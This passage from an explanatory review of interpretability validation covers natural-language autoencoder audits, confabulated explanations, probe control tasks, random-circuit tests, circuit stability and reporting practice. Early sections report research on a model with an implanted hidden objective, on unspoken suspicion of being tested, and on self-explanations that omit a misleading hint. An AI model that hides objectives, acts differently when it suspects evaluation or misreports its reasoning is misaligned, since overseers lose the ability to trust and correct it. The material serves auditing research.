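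### Checking the descriptions against known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used other tests. They gave the descriptions to a grader and asked it about facts they already knew, such as a user's occupation. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, it rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

They also tested whether edited descriptions had the predicted effects. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned rabbits. The team changed the theme from rabbits to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made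 Claude give more odd numbers. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit didn't contain the new answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile and seemed not to occur through Claude's public interface.

In the most persuasive case, the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the team could check outside the model, in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before Claude used it, so the team suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such examples.

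The NLA also let AI auditors find the objective implanted in Marks and colleagues' model without searching the training data, which SAEs did not reliably do. But the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already contained some information about the fictional Oxford paper. Its descriptions may have drawn on that information rather than on the activation. The team could test this by giving the same NLA activations from a version of Claude without the hidden objective and checking whether the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases. An auditor may not care where the clue came from, but the source matters if the description is supposed to explain a particular activation.

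A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify. The team found signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations Claude never mentioned it. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. The rate moved in the expected direction when the team steered Claude's activations, and it never rose when they made prompts more realistic. These results suggest that the measurement tracks something real, but they don't make it a reliable detector. In one evaluation, Claude said it suspected a test, but the descriptions of activations right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion.

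### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included a specific source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several points in the text. They recommend reading NLA explanations for themes and not trusting individual details.

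*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The original text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Yet a reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the text's actual continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently help with prediction even when it gets most of its details wrong.

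Some of the 76–93% of claims counted as unsupported may still describe the activation correctly, because a model may represent something that the text doesn't state, such as a likely next word. But this is hard to argue for an invented name that contradicts the text.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own NLAs. The studies used different models and judges, but better reconstruction did not reduce unsupported claims in either.

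Part of the problem may be that the reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "It lies on the east–west line" rules out two of the four directions. But east and west are opposites, so the reconstructor's best single guess has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the description helps by ruling out north. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims. But it still rewards prediction, so a false claim that helps the reconstructor can still increase the reward.

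Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so problems may become harder to catch from their outputs alone. For now, an NLA is best used to suggest what to investigate, as with the Russian answers.

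### What would falsify a self-explanation

A model's explanation of its own answer also needs testing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a false hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the hint in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

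The omission doesn't show whether the hint affected the explanation. A model might use the hint while composing its reasons and not mention it, or it might invent reasons from the answer alone. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene inside the model. But almost any intervention changes the output somewhat, so Eftekharizadeh compares each one with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which answer the hint named:

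specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The choice of control matters when testing whether an explanation used a hint. Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the hinted answer with R² = 0.95. Intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry, which many researchers would have accepted as proof that the explanation used the hint. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the hint named.

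None of the tests in the three main models gave enough evidence that the explanation used the hint. Another model passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass alongside other possible reasons for it. Under the proposed standard, a failed test means only that the claim is "not established", because the hint could have influenced the explanation through an untested route.

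## Controls, repeat runs and reporting

A control repeats an analysis on a system that lacks the claimed structure. If the result barely changes, the original result is not evidence for that structure. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because they tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem with a language model that had random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

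A standard statistical correction would remove those correlations, but it would not remove a result that is far better than chance and yet no better than the same method gets from a random network. Detecting that kind of result requires running the method on a random network as a control.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps for image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and checked how much the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, and compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

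Maps based on plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant, hardly changed when the weights were randomized, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. They looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

The measure of similarity also mattered. For a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in its map after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, lost their relation to the original map almost immediately, and someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

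If a map changes clearly when the network's weights are randomized, it depends on more than the image and the network's architecture. If it also changes clearly when the training labels are shuffled, it depends on how images relate to their labels. Neither result shows that the map is correct, since a program that turned the weights into random noise would pass both tests.

A method can also fail because of the task used to test it rather than its own quality, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. If an image contains only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. The paper used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object and ignore the others. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A good control therefore needs a task on which a correct explanation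 would differ from the random network's.

Randomising only one block of a network tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. The partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described earlier test how much a score depends on the SAE's own training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such controls need at most one extra run of the network, so computing time is rarely a good reason to omit them.

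### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations encode parts of speech, or that the probe has memorised which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these possibilities by giving every word a random label. If "dog" gets label 17, it keeps that label in every sentence, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

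The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

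High selectivity rules out memorisation as a full explanation of a probe's accuracy, but showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, which scored 74.48% on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the least prone to memorisation. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the activations. Activations often identify the word, and the word determines its label, so a probe may be reading the label from the activations rather than memorising it.

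The best control task depends on which shortcut is available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which measures how well a probe can do using position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures when position is held fixed. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

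### Random circuits of the same size

For circuits, the simplest control is a random circuit with the same number of edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* builds these by adding random paths from the network's input to its output. Complete paths make the comparison fairer because scattered edges would mostly connect to nothing.

The test uses 100 random circuits to check whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits that could be built this way. To pass at the 5% significance level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100, since it could easily beat 90 by luck.

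The published circuits did well. Those for indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than, the year-completion task, were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2's edges. Two circuits from smaller models, for Docstring and for induction (repeating an earlier sequence), beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. The paper also applied three stricter tests:

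- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full network on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
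| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The Docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists a pass, but fewer than half of the edges were significant in its appendix. Greater-Than failed minimality by a wide margin, as about half of its edges could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

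Equivalence is a strict standard. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the network on every input would fail completely, even though the difference hardly matters. Passing the independence test is limited evidence, because it means only that the test found no relationship, and the paper did not measure how often the test would miss one.

Beating random circuits of equal size shows that not just any connected circuit of that size would do as well. This test is easy to pass, because discovery methods choose edges for their effect on the output. The comparison should at least use prompts that were not used to find the circuit. Relying only on the damage from removing a circuit is also risky. With resampling, ablating all of GPT-2 did less damage, by one paper's measure, than ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit alone.

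### Variation across prompts, seeds and settings

A circuit that beats every random circuit can still change when someone repeats the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), using GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In one experiment they drew 100 samples with replacement from the same prompts and repeated the search on each sample. In others they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

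Overlap between circuits (the number of edges in both, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.56 for resampled prompts, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The paraphrase figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, so the next table averages only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three experiments.

| What changed | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the full network's |
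|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

In theory, resampling should vary the results about as much as drawing new datasets of the same size. The smaller variation across new prompts therefore suggests that the datasets differed in size or in some other way, not that circuits are more robust to new prompts than to resampled ones.

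Part of the variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean, so averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. Ordinary EAP added noise that often pushed the standard deviation above the mean. When many edges have similar scores, even small errors can change which ones are selected.

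Settings mattered even more in some cases. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains some of the low overlap, which could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. The two circuits disagreed with the full network almost equally often (19% and 20%), so that score gave no reason to prefer either. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings on GPT-2, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

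They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of their eight model-task combinations met this standard, and its circuit seems to have had just one edge. Seth and colleagues, however, describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across resamples. Their toolkit can select whole components instead of edges, which might make the results more stable, so anyone citing stability should report which of the two was selected as well as the overlap.

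Repeating a search with new random seeds matters most for methods that start from random values, such as subnetwork probing and SAEs. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting average agreement across seeds and separating the findings that recur from those that do not. Retraining the network with a new seed tests whether other networks learn the same mechanism. If they don't, an account of the original network could still be correct.

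Stability is also no guarantee of truth, since, as with SAEs, every run can make the same mistake.

### Reporting and audits

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers report them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu call for researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, and they audit earlier papers. None of the first ten papers they audited had a dedicated section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five presented a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed.

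A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would not have seen one. Between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a validation score as causal support, depending on how the team resolved disagreements between its two coders. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging whether assumptions were disclosed (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, the audits show that the omission occurs in prominent work but cannot establish how common it is.

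*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for review to continue after publication. It cites the dispute over networks that combine permutations, in which two conflicting accounts both passed peer review. It proposes a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which are often scattered across forums and private messages. Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as running a method on a random network or reporting unfavourable cases. Software would track which claims depend on which evidence, so that correcting one result would flag the claims that rely on it.

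Tracking dependencies seems especially useful here, because many methods were tested against the same few published circuits. But the platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need an active user community. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A team could satisfy a checklist item by running a random-network control on a task where it could not fail.

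Psychologists responded to false positives in their field partly with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. This suits circuit research well because researchers have so many choices of ablation, score and circuit size. It shouldn't apply to exploration, where the aim is to find hypotheses worth testing.

### A validation plan from start to finish

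Suppose a team claims that 40 of a language model's 8,000 edges choose between "is" and "are". The numbers are illustrative. The claim could mean that these edges are sufficient for the task, that they are necessary, or that no other edges can do it. The team decides to test all three meanings and writes down what would count against the claim.

| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
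|---|---|
| New prompts of the original kind | The circuit gives the model's answer on fewer than 90% |
| Random circuits | Any of 99 random circuits does as well |
| Repeat runs | Average overlap is below 0.8 |
| New kinds of sentence | The circuit gives the model's answer on fewer than 90% |
| Rival circuit | A largely different circuit does about as well |

The team then calibrates its discovery method on networks with known circuits, choosing networks as similar to the language model as possible. It adjusts the settings on eight networks and measures performance on twelve others, each with a different circuit. When the method returns as many edges as the true circuit contains, a median of 85% are correct, with a range of 60% to 95%. If the language model is similar enough to these networks, about 34 of the 40 edges should be correct, but the number could be as low as 24. If the method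 had done badly on these networks, the team would have needed to find out why before going on.

Before searching the language model, the team fixes the circuit size, the ablation and the score. The ablation will resample every edge outside the circuit from random sentences of the same form, half singular and half plural. The score will be the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, even when the model is wrong. An empty circuit should score about 50%, and the team checks that it does. The team also keeps 1,500 prompts out of the search for testing.

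The claimed circuit gives the model's answer on 94% of the test prompts, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The best of the 99 random circuits reaches 58%. If the claimed circuit were another random one, each of the 100 circuits would be equally likely to score highest, so p = 1/100. If three random circuits had matched or beaten it, p would have been 4/100. If the team had tried five candidate circuits and reported only the best, it would need to multiply the p-value by five.

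Next, the team repeats the search ten times with new seeds and new samples of prompts. On average, two of the circuits share 33 of their 40 edges. That is 33 of the 47 distinct edges in the pair, an overlap of 0.70, which falls short of the 0.8 standard. Meeting it requires about 36 shared edges. Twenty-eight edges appear in every run, but on their own they give the model's answer on only 81% of prompts. The team therefore can't defend the exact list of 40 edges or simply replace it with these 28.

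Testing the circuit on new sentence forms narrows the claim further. It scores 91% on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", so it isn't just matching the verb to the nearest noun. But it scores 62% on questions like "Where are the keys?", so the model must use other edges for questions.

Finally, the team uses another discovery method to look for a rival circuit. It finds one that shares only 10 edges with the original and scores 93%. The original scores slightly higher, but a small lead often doesn't mean a circuit is better, so the team doesn't rank one above the other. It then ablates each circuit in the full model. The model normally chooses the right verb 98% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 90% without the original circuit, 91% without the rival, and 55% without both. Ablating the original and 30 random edges, which removes as many edges as ablating both circuits, leaves accuracy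 at 89%. The model evidently has at least two ways to reach the answer, and each can largely replace the other.

The team could defend this conclusion: "With the other edges resampled, these 40 edges are enough to reproduce the model's choice between 'is' and 'are' on more than 90% of the statement prompts we tested. Twenty-eight of the edges appeared in all ten searches. A largely different circuit performs about as well, and neither circuit is necessary on its own. We have not explained how the model handles questions." The team can no longer make the broader claim that "these 40 edges do this task". It should publish its conclusion with the original criteria, including those the circuit failed.
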